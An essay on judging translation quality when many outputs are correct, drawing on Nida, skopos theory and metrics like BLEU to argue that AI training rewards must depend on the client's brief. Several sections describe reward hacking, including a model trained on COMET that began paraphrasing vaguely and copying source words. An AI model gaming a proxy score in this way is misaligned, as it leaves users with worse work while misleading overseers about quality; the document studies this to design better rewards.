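# Specifying quality when many outputs are correct: lessons from professional translation assessment

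## Many correct translations, one training score

Translation quality assessment is the branch of translation studies concerned with telling good translations from bad ones. Translators call the original the source text and the translation the target text. Assessment is persistently difficult because one source text has many good target texts. People who train AI systems face the same difficulty. They improve a model by scoring its outputs, but many of the tasks they want it to do, such as giving advice, explaining things and translating, have no single right output to compare with.

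Take an invented but ordinary line from a Spanish medicine leaflet: "No exceda la dosis indicada salvo prescripción médica". A translator might reasonably write any of these:

- (A) "Do not exceed the indicated dose except by medical prescription"
- (B) "Do not take more than the stated dose unless your doctor tells you to"
- (C) "Never take more than the label says unless a doctor has told you otherwise"

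This one would be wrong:

- (D) "Do not take the stated dose unless a doctor prescribes it"

Version A keeps close to the wording of the Spanish, which theorists call formal equivalence, while B and C aim for the effect the line has on a Spanish patient, which they call functional equivalence. The three also differ slightly in meaning, because "prescripción" can be a written prescription or simply a doctor's instruction. A suggests the first, and B and C use the second. Revisers could disagree about that choice, but they would all reject D because it forbids the normal dose to anyone without a prescription, even though it reads smoothly and uses nearly all the right words.

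The leaflet line has many right translations, as a poem does, but it can also be translated wrongly, just as a multiplication problem can be answered wrongly. The product of 17 and 24 is 408, so 407 is wrong, and a teacher who knows the product can mark any pupil's answer at a glance. Two good translations of a poem may give up different things, such as rhyme in one and imagery in the other, and readers can prefer either without anyone having made a mistake.

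Requirements can change which of these cases a line belongs to. The MHRA's *Label Warnings Guidance* (2026), from the UK medicines regulator, gives "Do not take more medicine than the label tells you to" as the warning for certain pharmacy medicines, but lets companies change its suggested wordings if this does not confuse patients. For paracetamol, *Packaging requirements*, a schedule to the UK's Human Medicines Regulations 2012, prescribes that exact sentence, followed by advice to see a doctor if the patient does not improve. The acceptable set (all outputs that would satisfy the requirements of the job) for this line on a paracetamol box therefore has only one member, which rules out version B. The prescribed wording does not always prevent overdoses, however. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes an overdose on medicines that carried exactly the warning the regulations require.

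Without such a rule, the acceptable set grows too fast for anyone to write it out in full, even for one sentence. Three openings, three ways of naming the limit and three ways of phrasing the exception combine freely into 27 versions of the leaflet line. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, combined alternatives in this way for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences with an average length of 24 words. Annotators typed in English equivalents for each phrase, and software combined them. A single annotator's network for an Arabic sentence held a median of 1.5 million translations. Merging all the annotators' networks phrase by phrase raised the median to about 210 billion for Arabic and 850 billion for Chinese. These counts are too high because some of the sentences are bad English, but the networks still missed translations that people had produced independently. Turning one of these into the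 closest translation in the network took edits equal to 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over outputs. Given the Spanish line, it might write A 45% of the time, C 45% and D 10%. The training software repeatedly samples some outputs, gets a number for each (the reward), and adjusts the model to make outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. No patient takes part in this process, so what the model learns depends on where the rewards come from.

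A short program can check the answer to the sum against 408. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning works well where there is such a ground truth, and that medical advice and explanations of a research area have none. For tasks like these, designers use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they want.

BLEU, the best-known proxy for quality in machine translation, compares a translation with references, which are existing translations of the same text. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues acknowledged that a sentence typically has many "perfect" translations, but they defined quality as closeness to a professional human translation. Their metric counts the words and sequences of up to four words that a translation shares with one or more references, and it penalizes translations that are too short. BLEU also gave researchers an early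 reason to try reinforcement learning. According to *RIVAL* (2025), researchers trained models to predict one word at a time but judged them by a score over a whole body of text, which ordinary gradient training cannot optimize directly.

In the leaflet example, a wrong translation can score highest. If B is the only reference, the wrong version, D, shares 8 of its 11 words with it, while C shares 7 of 14 and A only 4 of 10. D also leads on longer word sequences, and it stays ahead after the deduction for shortness. Adding C as a second reference raises D's count to 9 of 11, because C contains the word "a", but leaves A's count unchanged. The policy described above never produces B's exact wording, so D would earn the highest reward and training would increase its share from 10%. Papineni and colleagues did not design BLEU for this use. They wrote that it need match human judgement only when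 averaged over a test corpus, and that scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement.

For open-ended tasks, many designers now use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria combined into one score. A judge (some papers say "verifier"), which may be a person or another model, decides whether an output meets each criterion. In other set-ups, the judge picks the better of two outputs. A rubric for the leaflet line might give three points for forbidding more than the stated dose, two for keeping the doctor's exception and one for everyday words. Version B earns all six, and A perhaps five. D deserves one, but a hasty judge that sees "unless a doctor" may add the two points for the exception and award three. Error-based frameworks such as MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) instead deduct points for faults.

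A rubric and the judge applying it can fail separately, and experimenters try to tell these failures apart. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one model to judge outputs during training, and that model's marks make up the proxy score. A panel of three stronger models from different families marks the same outputs against the same rubric, counting a criterion as met only if all three agree. Any gap between the two scores points to a fault in the training judge. The comparison cannot reveal a fault in the rubric, because both scores are based on it.

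### Grading and optimizing

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score while the intended quality stagnates or falls. *Rubric Dropout* and *RubricArmor* (2026) both trace the pattern to earlier work on learned reward models, where optimizing past a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted "gold" model. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states as the principle that a proxy metric stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This explanation is rather thin because it doesn't cover why people thought the measure was good in the first place.

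*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes how a designer pictures ordinary behaviour and chooses a score that tracks the goal there. Suppose the task is to control a few self-driving cars among many human drivers, and the goal is to cut everyone's total commuting time. Average speed looks like a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in normal traffic.

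Their definition has two parts. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the score used in training, and π₀ for a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. R̃ counts as a proxy if

corr(R̃, R) = r > 0

over the situations and actions that π₀ produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing R̃ leads to a policy π with

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R),

where J is the average true reward a policy collects, with later rewards discounted. The correlation requirement excludes a silly case: training on −R would also ruin the true reward, but nobody would have called −R a proxy. The comparison with π₀ sets a threshold, so a policy that ends up merely mediocre has not hacked anything. This is stricter than the everyday usage, which counts stagnation too. In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and the training of language models on human feedback, Laidlaw and colleagues found the same sequence.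 Proxy and true reward correlated under the base policy, the correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy, and the true reward ended below its starting level.

A correlation between score and quality measured on ordinary outputs doesn't show how well the score works on outputs that ordinary behaviour never produces. Optimizing for the score pushes a system toward those outputs if they score well. A score's success in either grading or optimizing is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in the other.

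BLEU has been through both. Papineni and colleagues used it to grade three commercial translation systems and two human translators on about 500 Chinese sentences. The systems scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the humans 0.19 and 0.26. Human judges put the five in the same order. (That the better human reached only 0.26 is what one would expect if good translations are as numerous as Dreyer and Marcu found.)

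In *Climbing Mount BLEU*, Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016) took German news texts that a standard system had translated into English and optimized the translations for BLEU. A program proposed random changes to the wording and word order, and they kept a change only if it raised the score. The mean score over 52 documents rose from 19.3 to 50.4 on a 100-point scale. They then compared the old and new versions of 100 sentences without knowing which was which, and preferred the old version in 59 cases and the new one in 23, with 18 ties. Sentences that got worse often got much worse. One was originally advice to talk to a doctor before deciding on a procedure, but after optimization it began "the important thing is to have a doctor performed but, with to take it". This nonsensical version shared eight four-word sequences with the reference translation, while the system's clumsy but understandable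 original shared none.

This was a harsher test than most training runs, because the program had access to the reference and Smith and colleagues had switched off the components that normally keep the English fluent. But the problem persists under milder conditions and with a better metric. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes training a language model on COMET, a learned metric meant to capture meaning, whereas BLEU counts matching words. The COMET score stayed high while BLEU fell quickly, and the model began to paraphrase vaguely or copy words from the source text. The fall in BLEU is weak evidence of worse translation, since a good paraphrase also loses BLEU points, but the copied source words are stronger evidence.

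### Two meanings of "quality"

Both metrics come from a field whose researchers wanted a single measure of quality. Liu, Lo and colleagues, in *Evaluation Briefs* (2024), trace how machine-translation researchers asked people to judge output. Early campaigns used five- or seven-point scales for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency. Later ones had annotators rank translations from best to worst, with no guidance on what would make one better, and still later ones used a slider from 0 to 100. When annotators disagreed, organizers tended to change the scale or standardize the scores. Liu and colleagues connect this search for a single "objective" measure with leaderboards, and with the fact that optimizing one target is much easier than optimizing several that conflict.

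Translation scholars, by contrast, started from equivalence with the source text, found it too rigid for the many purposes translations serve, and turned to the purpose and audience of each one. Liu and colleagues give the example of medical information, which needs one kind of translation for healthcare workers and another for a public announcement. Version A of the leaflet line might pass in a document for pharmacists and still be a poor choice for the box. An evaluator who hasn't been told which use is intended has to guess whether the translation is suitable.

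The two fields have since moved closer. *Quality in Human and Machine Translation* (Hiebl and Gromann, 2023) surveyed 41 publications from 2012 to 2022 and found that people from both fields had co-written eight of them. Machine-translation researchers had begun to consider context and readability, and translation scholars had begun to take an interest in automatic metrics. Hiebl and Gromann still thought the main challenge was to design metrics that account for context and purpose, which are hard to measure.

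Translation scholars also disagree among themselves. In *Defining Translation Quality* (2014), Koby, Fields and three colleagues agree that quality must be defined before it can be measured. They also agree that a translation needs some accuracy, which depends on both the source and target texts, and some fluency, which depends on the target text alone. But they give two rival definitions of quality. The narrow one requires a translation to convey the whole message, including nuance and style, in correct and culturally appropriate language. The broad one requires the accuracy and fluency that the audience and purpose call for, along with anything else the client and translator have negotiated. The five could not agree, for example, on whether raw machine translation is a quality translation when it meets its agreed specifications and serves its purpose. This disagreement stemmed from a more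 basic one about whether the translation industry should adopt the principles of quality management, a discipline that judges a product against its customers' expectations.

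## Formal and functional equivalence

Both of these definitions expect a translation to match its source in some way, but no translation can match it in every way. Eugene Nida, an American linguist who spent decades helping people translate the Bible into their own languages, built a theory on this. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) argues that translations can't be fully exact because no two languages have the same word meanings or the same ways of arranging words. A translator therefore has to choose what to preserve.

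A good choice between formal and functional equivalence depends on the message, the translator's purpose and the audience. Some Old Testament poems are acrostics, so their form matters a great deal, whereas in the Sermon on the Mount the content matters far more than the style. E. V. Rieu put Homer's verse into English prose because English readers are not used to stories in verse. Translators who weigh these factors differently will produce different translations, and Nida concludes that "there will always be a variety of valid answers" to the question of whether a translation is good.

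### Nida's two kinds of equivalence

Formal equivalence means matching the source's form and content as closely as possible, so that poetry is translated as poetry, and each sentence and concept has a direct counterpart. A strict practitioner translates nouns as nouns and verbs as verbs, keeps sentences whole, and always uses the same English word for a given source word. Nida's clearest example is the "gloss translation", such as an English version of a medieval French text for students who know no French but want to see how the original works. A gloss translation of the New Testament keeps the instruction to greet one another "with a holy kiss" and explains in a footnote that this was a customary greeting.

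Dynamic equivalence, which Nida later called functional equivalence, means that a translation's readers should have substantially the same relationship to the message as the original readers had. Nida's example is J. B. Phillips's New Testament, where the holy kiss becomes "a hearty handshake all around". Similarly, a translator working for people who have never seen snow might turn "white as snow" into "white as egret feathers", if that is their phrase for anything very white.

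Nida also defined a dynamic-equivalence translation as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message", which ties the translator to the source as well as to the readers. "Mentally distressed" might sound more natural today than "demon possessed", but Nida counts it as an error because it misrepresents life in the period the text describes. Nida did not think every translation should aim for dynamic equivalence. *Lengua y cultura en la obra de Eugene A. Nida* (Fernández-Miranda-Nida, 2017), a defence by Nida's widow, recounts an exchange in Prague in which the translation scholar Anthony Pym asked whether preferring dynamic equivalence was an oversimplification. Nida replied that the two kinds are ends of a range, and that there are sometimes good reasons to prefer the more formal options.

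By 1986, when Nida and Jan de Waard published a book on Bible translation, "functional equivalence" had replaced "dynamic equivalence" as the term. *The Harm of Dynamic Equivalence* (John of Japan, 2019), a forum post by a teacher of Bible translation, attributes the change to misuse of the earlier term. A forum post is weak evidence, but Carson, in an essay on Bible translation, likewise says that "dynamic equivalence" suffered from its popularity because people adopted it without understanding its limits. The new name also suits the 1986 book, which treats words, grammar and rhetoric as forms that all carry meaning. The translator's task is to find forms in the target language that serve the same functions.

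### How these differ from related distinctions

The old contrast between literal and free translation is mainly about how closely a translator follows the words. Formal equivalence also covers features such as verse form, which a literal prose version of a sonnet loses. Functional equivalence is stricter than "free" suggests, because the translation must still reflect the meaning and intent of the source.

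House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, distinguishes overt from covert translation. An overt translation openly presents a text from another culture. Readers of a Spanish politician's speech in a British newspaper know it was meant for Spaniards, and House likens such readers to eavesdroppers. A covert translation serves the same purpose as the source and reads as if it had been written in the new culture, which suits a text like a medicine leaflet. The translator may apply a "cultural filter", adapting the text to local conventions, but House wants evidence that the conventions differ.

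*(C)overt translation* (Baumgarten, 2026) describes House's overt and covert translation as two ways of achieving equivalence of function, so they don't correspond to formal and functional equivalence. A covert translation has to reproduce the source's function, while an overt one gives readers access to the function the source had for its original audience. If the translator adds a new purpose, as in a simplified edition for children, House calls the result a "version" rather than a translation.

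*Exploring Translation Theories* (Pym, 2014) distinguishes natural from directional equivalence. Theories of natural equivalence assume that two expressions had the same value before anyone translated them, so a translator can go from "Friday" to "viernes" and back again. In theories of directional equivalence, the translator chooses among several options, and translating back may not recover the source. In one of Pym's examples, a German translation renders "Eton" as "one of the elite English schools". German readers learn what they need to know, but nobody translating the phrase back could tell which school it was. With "brother", a translator into Chinese must instead add detail, by specifying whether the brother is older or younger. The leaflet line is also directional, since A, B and C all start from the same Spanish.

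The philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is much stronger than anything claimed so far. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit-part" would fit every observation equally well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine thought that no fact makes one of these translations right, not merely that the right one is hard to discover. In passages collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), Quine also says that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers do but produce English sentences that are not interchangeable. Versions A, B and C of the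 leaflet line are a much more ordinary case, because they can usually replace one another and everyone agrees on what dose they forbid. Pym connects Quine's thesis with the familiar fact that translators disagree with each other's translations, but one can accept that fact, and reject version D, without accepting the thesis.

### A pun, a contract, a kiss and a leaflet

Puns are hard to translate with either kind of equivalence. Pym gives the example of a comedian's line: "She was given a violin lesson for free, with no strings attached." In Spanish, the literal "sin cuerdas atadas" mentions strings but is not an idiom, and "sin compromiso" (without obligation) gives the idiom's meaning without the pun. To make the audience laugh, a translator may have to write a different joke, which preserves the effect but almost nothing else. Occasionally the target language has a matching pun. The Hebrew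 of Genesis plays on "ish" (man) and "isshah" (woman), and Nida points out that English has a similar pair. Otherwise, a translator who cares about the form can only explain it in a note, which usually loses the humor.

Formal equivalence suits contracts, and Jeremy Munday's textbook *Introducing Translation Studies* associates it with legal and academic work. Suppose a Spanish lease contains the clause "El arrendatario podrá desistir del contrato con un preaviso de treinta días". For an English judge who needs to know what the parties agreed, a good translation would be "The tenant may withdraw from the contract with thirty days' notice". "You can move out if you give a month's notice" is friendlier, but moving out doesn't necessarily end a contract and a month isn't always thirty days. Using the same English word for each Spanish term throughout also helps, as Nida says it does for some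 readers of Plato. A lawyer who finds "tenant" in one clause and "occupier" in the next may think they are different people. The translation is overt because the judge isn't bound by the clause and only has to see how it binds the people who signed it.

The best translation of the holy kiss depends on why people are reading. Someone who wants to know how early Christians behaved needs the kiss, while a congregation looking for guidance on how to greet each other might do better with Phillips's handshake. Critics have still disliked his solution, and Susan Bassnett, whom John of Japan quotes, thought it inadequate and in poor taste. Such changes are not unusual. *Introducing Translation Studies* mentions Arabic translations of Harry Potter in which a kiss on the cheek becomes a wave and a goodbye. Keeping a gesture can also mislead readers. According to Pym, a nod means agreement in western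 Europe and disagreement in Turkey, so a translator who keeps the nod may reverse a character's answer.

The leaflet line is like the contract because its translation must preserve the dose limit exactly, and it is like the kiss because people should act on it. Version A might be good enough for pharmacists, but patients need B or C. Version D is not formally equivalent, because Nida's definition of formal equivalence covers concepts as well as words.

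### Closeness to the source as an objective

Formal closeness is attractive as a reward because much of it is easy to check. A program can test whether every sentence has a counterpart, whether the numbers match and whether each term always has the same translation. People can sometimes judge closeness without knowing the target language. Fernández-Miranda-Nida quotes Nida's account of reviewing a Gospel of John in Yipounou, a language spoken in Cameroon that Nida did not know. Nida knew enough French to see that the text followed a well-known French version almost word for word. It would have scored very well for closeness, but the local people could not understand it.

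Training on such a reward would push a policy to write like this, or worse. Nida mentions the Concordant Version of the New Testament, which sticks so rigidly to one English word per source word that some passages are almost meaningless. The closest possible match to the source is the source itself, so a crude enough measure would score an untranslated text highest. The model that began copying source words when trained on COMET had moved slightly in this direction.

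Back-translation looks like a way round the problem. Someone translates the target text back into the source language without seeing the original, and an evaluator compares the two. With the leaflet line, the results might be:

| Version | Back into Spanish | Words of the original recovered (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| A | No exceda la dosis indicada salvo por prescripción médica | 8 |
| B | No tome más de la dosis indicada a menos que se lo diga su médico | 4 |
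| D | No tome la dosis indicada a menos que un médico la recete | 4 |

When scored by counting words, the test favours A and does not separate a good translation for patients from a dangerous one. As before, it is biased towards wording that stays close to the source, because that wording is the easiest to recover. It can also accept nonsense. Nida's example is the biblical idiom "gird up the loins of your mind", which in some languages would be translated literally as "put a belt around the hips of your thoughts". A back-translator could recover most of the idiom from that, although it may mean nothing to its readers. The natural rendering, "get ready in your thinking", would match the source less closely when translated back, because it leaves out the belt and the hips.

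The test works better when the evaluator compares meanings. Any Spanish speaker can see from the back-translation that D forbids the normal dose and B does not. Pym suggests that even a fairly free translation might pass if one specifies the level at which the two texts should match. For example, the German name of the game show *The Price is Right* means "the price is hot", which keeps a rhyme but not the sense. This is a sound reply, but comparing meanings requires a judge, and closeness was attractive largely because words can be counted without one. A judge who sees only the Spanish could also miss that the English was stilted.

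Defenders of formal equivalence can also argue that stilted text is sometimes justified. Nida calls such translations "perfectly valid" for certain messages and audiences, including linguists who want to see how a foreign sentence works. Ernst-August Gutt, a linguist and translation consultant whom Pym discusses, goes further. He wants readers to interpret a translation in its original context and makes them responsible for bridging the gap between that context and their own. This is much less reasonable to ask of a patient with a headache than of a student of medieval French.

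### Equal effect as an objective

An equal effect on readers is closer to what most clients want, but it is hard to observe. *Introducing Translation Studies* reports the objections of van den Broeck and Larose, who ask how and on whom anyone would measure the effect, and how one text could have the same effect in two cultures and periods. House adds that researchers have tried reading-aloud tests and ratings, but that none of these methods captured anything as complex as translation quality.

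No one can observe how an old text's first audience responded, so that response can't be compared with the response of the translation's readers. Nida admitted that translators are not always sure how the first audience responded. He cited the Victorian critic Matthew Arnold in support of equal effect, but a commentary on the website Bible Research shows that the quotation is spurious and that Arnold rejected the idea because "we cannot possibly tell" how the Iliad affected its first hearers. Arnold proposed asking scholars who know Greek and appreciate poetry whether the translation affects them as the original does. Nida similarly suggested that a person who knows both languages and cultures well should be able to say of the translation, "That is just the way we would say it."

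These proposals make the comparison possible by having one person react to both texts. But people who know both languages don't need a translation. A bilingual pharmacist may find version A clear when a patient would not. A modern leaflet allows a better answer to the objection, because both sets of readers are alive and experimenters can ask people in each group what dose they would take.

Even then, equal effect may be the wrong target. If one Spanish patient in ten misreads the original line, an English version with the same effect would mislead one patient in ten. Nida's remark about the first audience covers how they "were supposed to respond" as well as how they did, and the intended response is a much better objective for a leaflet.

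A more serious worry for training is that a policy could increase the effect on readers by being less faithful to the source. *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* reports that Peter Newmark, a British translation scholar, complained that Nida's theory gives too much weight to readers and too little to the author. House makes the related point that tests of readers' responses largely ignore the source, so they cannot even establish that a text is a translation. Suppose the leaflet line became "Take this medicine in whatever way feels right for you". Patients might well rate it as clear, friendly and natural, and if they saw only the English, they couldn't know that the limit had disappeared.

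The effect a translator wants may also differ from the one the source had. *Introducing Translation Studies* summarizes Edwin Gentzler's criticism that Nida's method was designed to convert readers to Protestant Christianity. Korak and Schögler (2025), in *In the Name of Nida*, argue that Nida's standing in translation studies has helped legitimize evangelical missionary work.

Nida's defenders have a good reply to the charge that Nida simply wanted to please readers. Nida wrote that a dynamic translation is "not merely another message" resembling the source, and gave meaning priority over style when the two conflict. In an interview with Christianity Today, Nida described a translator in New Guinea who wanted to turn all the Bible's sheep into pigs, because pigs were the important animals there. Nida objected that pigs were not kosher in the Old Testament, recommended a footnote, and said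 that the readers were smart enough to understand the difference. But Nida relied on knowledge of the source to make this objection, so a reward based on readers' responses would still need a separate check on meaning.

Other theorists have stopped treating equal effect as something to measure. Pym, who finds related views in Gutt and in Gideon Toury, regards equivalence as a belief that users hold on trust, since checking every decision would take too much effort. This may well describe how most people use translations, but it would be a very bad training objective because the policy would only need to produce translations that look faithful.

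Functional equivalence also leaves open which readers count. Nida distinguishes children, people who have just learned to read, ordinary literate adults and specialists, and argues that no single translation can serve them all. Even the original audience can be hard to identify. Bible translators often say that the New Testament was written in the language of "the man in the street", but Nida notes that many of its messages were for people in the congregation, who already knew expressions that would puzzle outsiders. The natural solution is to choose the audience first and judge the translation by its effect on them. Skopos theory, which puts the translation's purpose ahead of the source text's function, starts with this choice.

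## The purpose of a translation and the client's brief

Hans Vermeer, a German translation scholar, founded skopos theory in the late 1970s and named it after the Greek word for purpose. Schäffner's encyclopedia entry *Skopos theory* links its rise to the growing need to translate contracts, tourist guides and instructions for use, where a translator can hardly ignore who will read the result and why. Vermeer's main rule is that a translation's purpose determines how to translate, and that the client's needs determine the purpose. The translation must also make sense to its intended readers and keep some relationship with the source. Vermeer doesn't specify which relationship, because that also depends on the purpose.

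Katharina Reiss, who developed the theory with Vermeer, gave evaluators a new term, adequacy. *Adäquatheit und Äquivalenz* defines adequacy as a relation between means and an end, and equivalence as a relation between two texts. (Machine-translation researchers use "adequacy" differently, for a quality they score alongside fluency.) A word-for-word translation can be adequate for a linguist studying an unfamiliar language, although as a text it is not equivalent to its source. Equivalence becomes the goal only when the translation should serve the same function for its readers as the source did for its own. Reiss and Vermeer treat this as a special case in *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action* (2014), the English version of their 1984 book. Vermeer's half sets out the general theory, and Reiss's half covers translations whose purpose requires equivalent functions. Nida's functional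 equivalence is therefore one purpose among many. Faithfulness to the source is another, so skopos theory does not favour free translation as such.

For the special case, Reiss sorted texts into three types. Informative texts convey facts, expressive texts are works of art, and operative texts are meant to persuade readers to do something. The type helps a translator decide what to preserve when a translation can't keep everything. Reiss compares a poem by Eichendorff, in which repeated initial sounds imitate the beating of waves, with the advertising slogan "Milch macht Müde munter" (roughly, "milk perks up the tired"), in which repeated initial sounds make the line catchy. Reiss suggests translating the slogan into Spanish as "Leche – deleite de listos" ("milk, delight of the clever"), which drops the reference to tired people but is still catchy and still praises milk.

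Even when a translation's function is fixed, the translator still has choices. Reiss gives three German versions of the joke "Is life worth living? It depends upon the liver!", asks whether any of them is the best, and concludes that several translations can be equivalent to one source text.

### One line under two briefs

Suppose two clients order an English translation of the leaflet line, "No exceda la dosis indicada salvo prescripción médica". One is a company that will sell the medicine in Britain, where no regulation fixes the wording for this product. The other is a law firm. Its client took more than the stated dose after a doctor recommended it over the phone, fell ill, and is suing the manufacturer. The two sides disagree about whether the Spanish leaflet allowed this. The clients' briefs might look like this:

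| | Patient leaflet | Court exhibit |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Adults with no medical training | A judge and lawyers who can't read Spanish |
| Purpose | Patients take a safe dose | The court learns what the Spanish leaflet told patients |
| Closeness to the source | Same limit and same exception | Phrase by phrase where English allows, with ambiguities noted |
| Style | Short, everyday words | As formal as the Spanish |
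| Better version | B: "Do not take more than the stated dose unless your doctor tells you to" | A: "Do not exceed the indicated dose except by medical prescription" |

Version B is better for patients. Version A is stiff, and a patient whose doctor has verbally recommended a higher dose might wonder whether that counts as a "medical prescription".

In court, that is the point in dispute. B settles it in the patient's favour, and a judge who read only B would not know that the point was open to dispute. A keeps the phrase that the lawyers need to discuss. A isn't neutral either, so a careful translator would add a note on the two senses of "prescripción". Version D, which forbids the normal dose to anyone without a prescription, fails under both briefs.

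The exhibit also has a different function from its source, since it informs a court and does not instruct patients. Christiane Nord, who translated Reiss and Vermeer's book into English, argues in *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium* that many translations of legal texts are not supposed to have legal force. She therefore rejects some scholars' claim that a legal translation must always reproduce the legal effects of its source. Nord (2018) also describes how the Brazilian translator Mauricio Mendonça Cardozo experimented by translating a German novella by Theodor Storm twice, once keeping the North German setting and once moving the story to the Brazilian backlands.

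### Who sets the purpose, and within what limits

A manufacturer that wanted to sell more tablets could order an English leaflet without the dose limit, and the translation would serve the client's purpose. Critics of skopos theory have worried about such cases from the start, and Pym wrote of "mercenary experts" who would fight under any flag that paid them. Werner Koller, a defender of equivalence, argued that the source text must remain the standard whatever the purpose, and that anything else is adaptation. Schäffner reports the reply that paraphrase and explanation are a natural part of translation once its purpose is considered. That reply may settle whether such texts count as translations, but a leaflet without the dose limit is equally dangerous whether it is called a translation or an adaptation.

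It is also unclear who decides what makes a translation good. Vermeer lets the client choose the purpose but leaves the translator, as the expert, to decide what role the source text should play. Nord adds that readers decide whether the text works for them. Clients may not know what they need. Koby and colleagues observe that clients who agreed that style was unimportant often change their minds when they see the finished translation.

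Chesterman (2017), in *Skopos theory*, asks whether the theory describes what translators do or prescribes what they should do. The difference matters for grading because an evaluator cannot tell good work from bad just by knowing that purposes guide translators. Whoever wrote version D presumably had a purpose too. An evaluator has to treat the purpose as a standard and know whose purpose it is.

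In *Manipulation and Loyalty in Functional Translation*, an article reprinted in Victoria Taki's 2018 thesis, Nord answers the mercenary charge with a principle called loyalty. Fidelity is a likeness between two texts, whereas loyalty is the translator's responsibility to the author, the client and the readers. A purpose is acceptable only if the translator can pursue it without betraying any of them. In the tablet example, the manufacturer is both author and client, so only loyalty to the readers could rule out the purpose it chooses.

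One of Nord's examples is *En Cuba*, an enthusiastic book about revolutionary Cuba by the Nicaraguan priest Ernesto Cardenal. The 1972 German translation reads like a moderate and fairly objective travel report, and omits the dedication to the Cuban people and Fidel Castro. This may have suited a West German publisher who was nervous about a pro-Communist author. But the translation misled German readers about Cardenal's views, and Cardenal was in no position to notice. Nord thinks the translator should have argued with the publisher and, if necessary, turned the job down.

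In another example, Fullat wrote in a Spanish textbook that certain philosophers' positivism made him want to vomit. The German translators wrote that the positivism was "hard to bear", because the literal version would have damaged Fullat's standing among German academics. Nord approves, but admits that Fullat would probably have insisted on the literal version if the translators had asked him.

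These two cases suggest that people can check some of a translator's loyalty but must take the rest on trust. Nord concedes that translators could easily deceive their partners without anyone noticing, since only the translators know both cultures. Nord also says that loyalty may oblige them to disclose their purposes and justify their decisions. An outsider who reads both languages could still find the missing dedication in minutes. They could find the softened insult just as fast, but would then have to decide whether softening it served Fullat's interests even though he probably would not have wanted it. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and comparing the texts would not settle it.

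### What the client specifies and what goes without saying

Loyalty limits the purpose from outside. Translators also disagree about whether some requirements hold for every job, even if the client never mentions them. This is the main difference between the narrow and broad definitions of translation quality that Koby and colleagues set out in 2014:

| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
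| A quality translation | Conveys the whole message and usually reads like an original | Suits the audience and purpose and meets all agreed specifications |
| Minimum standard | The same for every job | Varies with audience and purpose |
| Raw machine translation for a reader who only wants the gist | Not a translation | Can be a quality translation |
| A client who asks for rough work | The translator still owes the minimum | Translator and client negotiate |
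| Error categories in a metric | Some are compulsory, such as meaning and terminology | All are negotiable |

Supporters of the broad definition point to jobs where polishing the translation does harm. An analyst translating intercepted messages may have instructions to leave spelling mistakes alone unless they could affect a military decision, because the information loses value by the hour. Supporters of the narrow definition reply that theirs matches how professionals think. One of the five authors watched a veteran translator at NATO reject a broad definition after several hours of debate.

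The broad camp regards the narrow definition as a special case in which many of the specifications are filled in beforehand, but the narrow camp does not accept this. The paper suggests a compromise in which the industry would publish minimum standards for ordinary situations, and anyone who wanted to go below them would need a reason and everyone's agreement. This seems right for the leaflet, because a client should get the correct dose limit without asking for it and should at least have to say so if they want it removed.

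Melby, Fields and colleagues (2014), in *Defining the Landscape of Translation*, a companion article by the same five people, list 21 things that a client and translator may need to settle. Five describe the source, including its subject, length and original audience, and the translator can often work these out from the document. Eight describe the translation itself:

- target language, including the regional variety and any required terminology
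- audience
- purpose
- content correspondence, such as a full translation or a summary
- register, from formal to familiar
- file format and medium
- style, including any style guide
- layout

The other eight cover how the work is arranged, such as who revises the text, which reference materials to use, who holds the copyright, the deadline, and the price.

These entries can require what would otherwise be a fault. English-to-German subtitles must be about 30% shorter than the dialogue for viewers to keep up, so the translator has to leave things out. A translator of song lyrics may sacrifice exact meaning for rhyme and metre if the translation will be sung, but not if a scholar will use it to analyse what the lyrics are about. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) uses a shorter list and treats three items as essential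 to every job: purpose, audience, and style or tone.

### A reward that depends on the brief

Let x be the source, y the output and b the brief. A score s(x, y) that ignores the brief ranks A and B the same way for every client. The leaflet company needs s(x, B) > s(x, A) and the law firm needs s(x, A) > s(x, B), so at least one of them gets the wrong ranking. A better judge would not fix this, because the score has to depend on the brief too, as s(x, y, b).

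Suppose that translation A scores 0.5 for a patient leaflet and 0.9 for use in court, that translation B scores 0.9 and 0.4, and that 70% of jobs are leaflets. Averaged over all jobs, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.75. Training on this average would make B more likely for every job, including court work. Giving the brief only to the judge that scores the translations would not help, because a policy that can't tell the jobs apart would still get the highest average score by always writing B. If the policy and the judge both have the brief, the policy can write B for patients and A for lawyers, and score 0.9 each time.

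Existing metrics penalize translations for suiting their purpose. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had language models translate English sentences into five languages, with and without a short instruction about the audience, tone and purpose. One sentence was "I am glad that you agree", a sarcastic message between friends. The French translation used the formal "vous" without the instruction, but with it the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", which is much more like a message from a friend.

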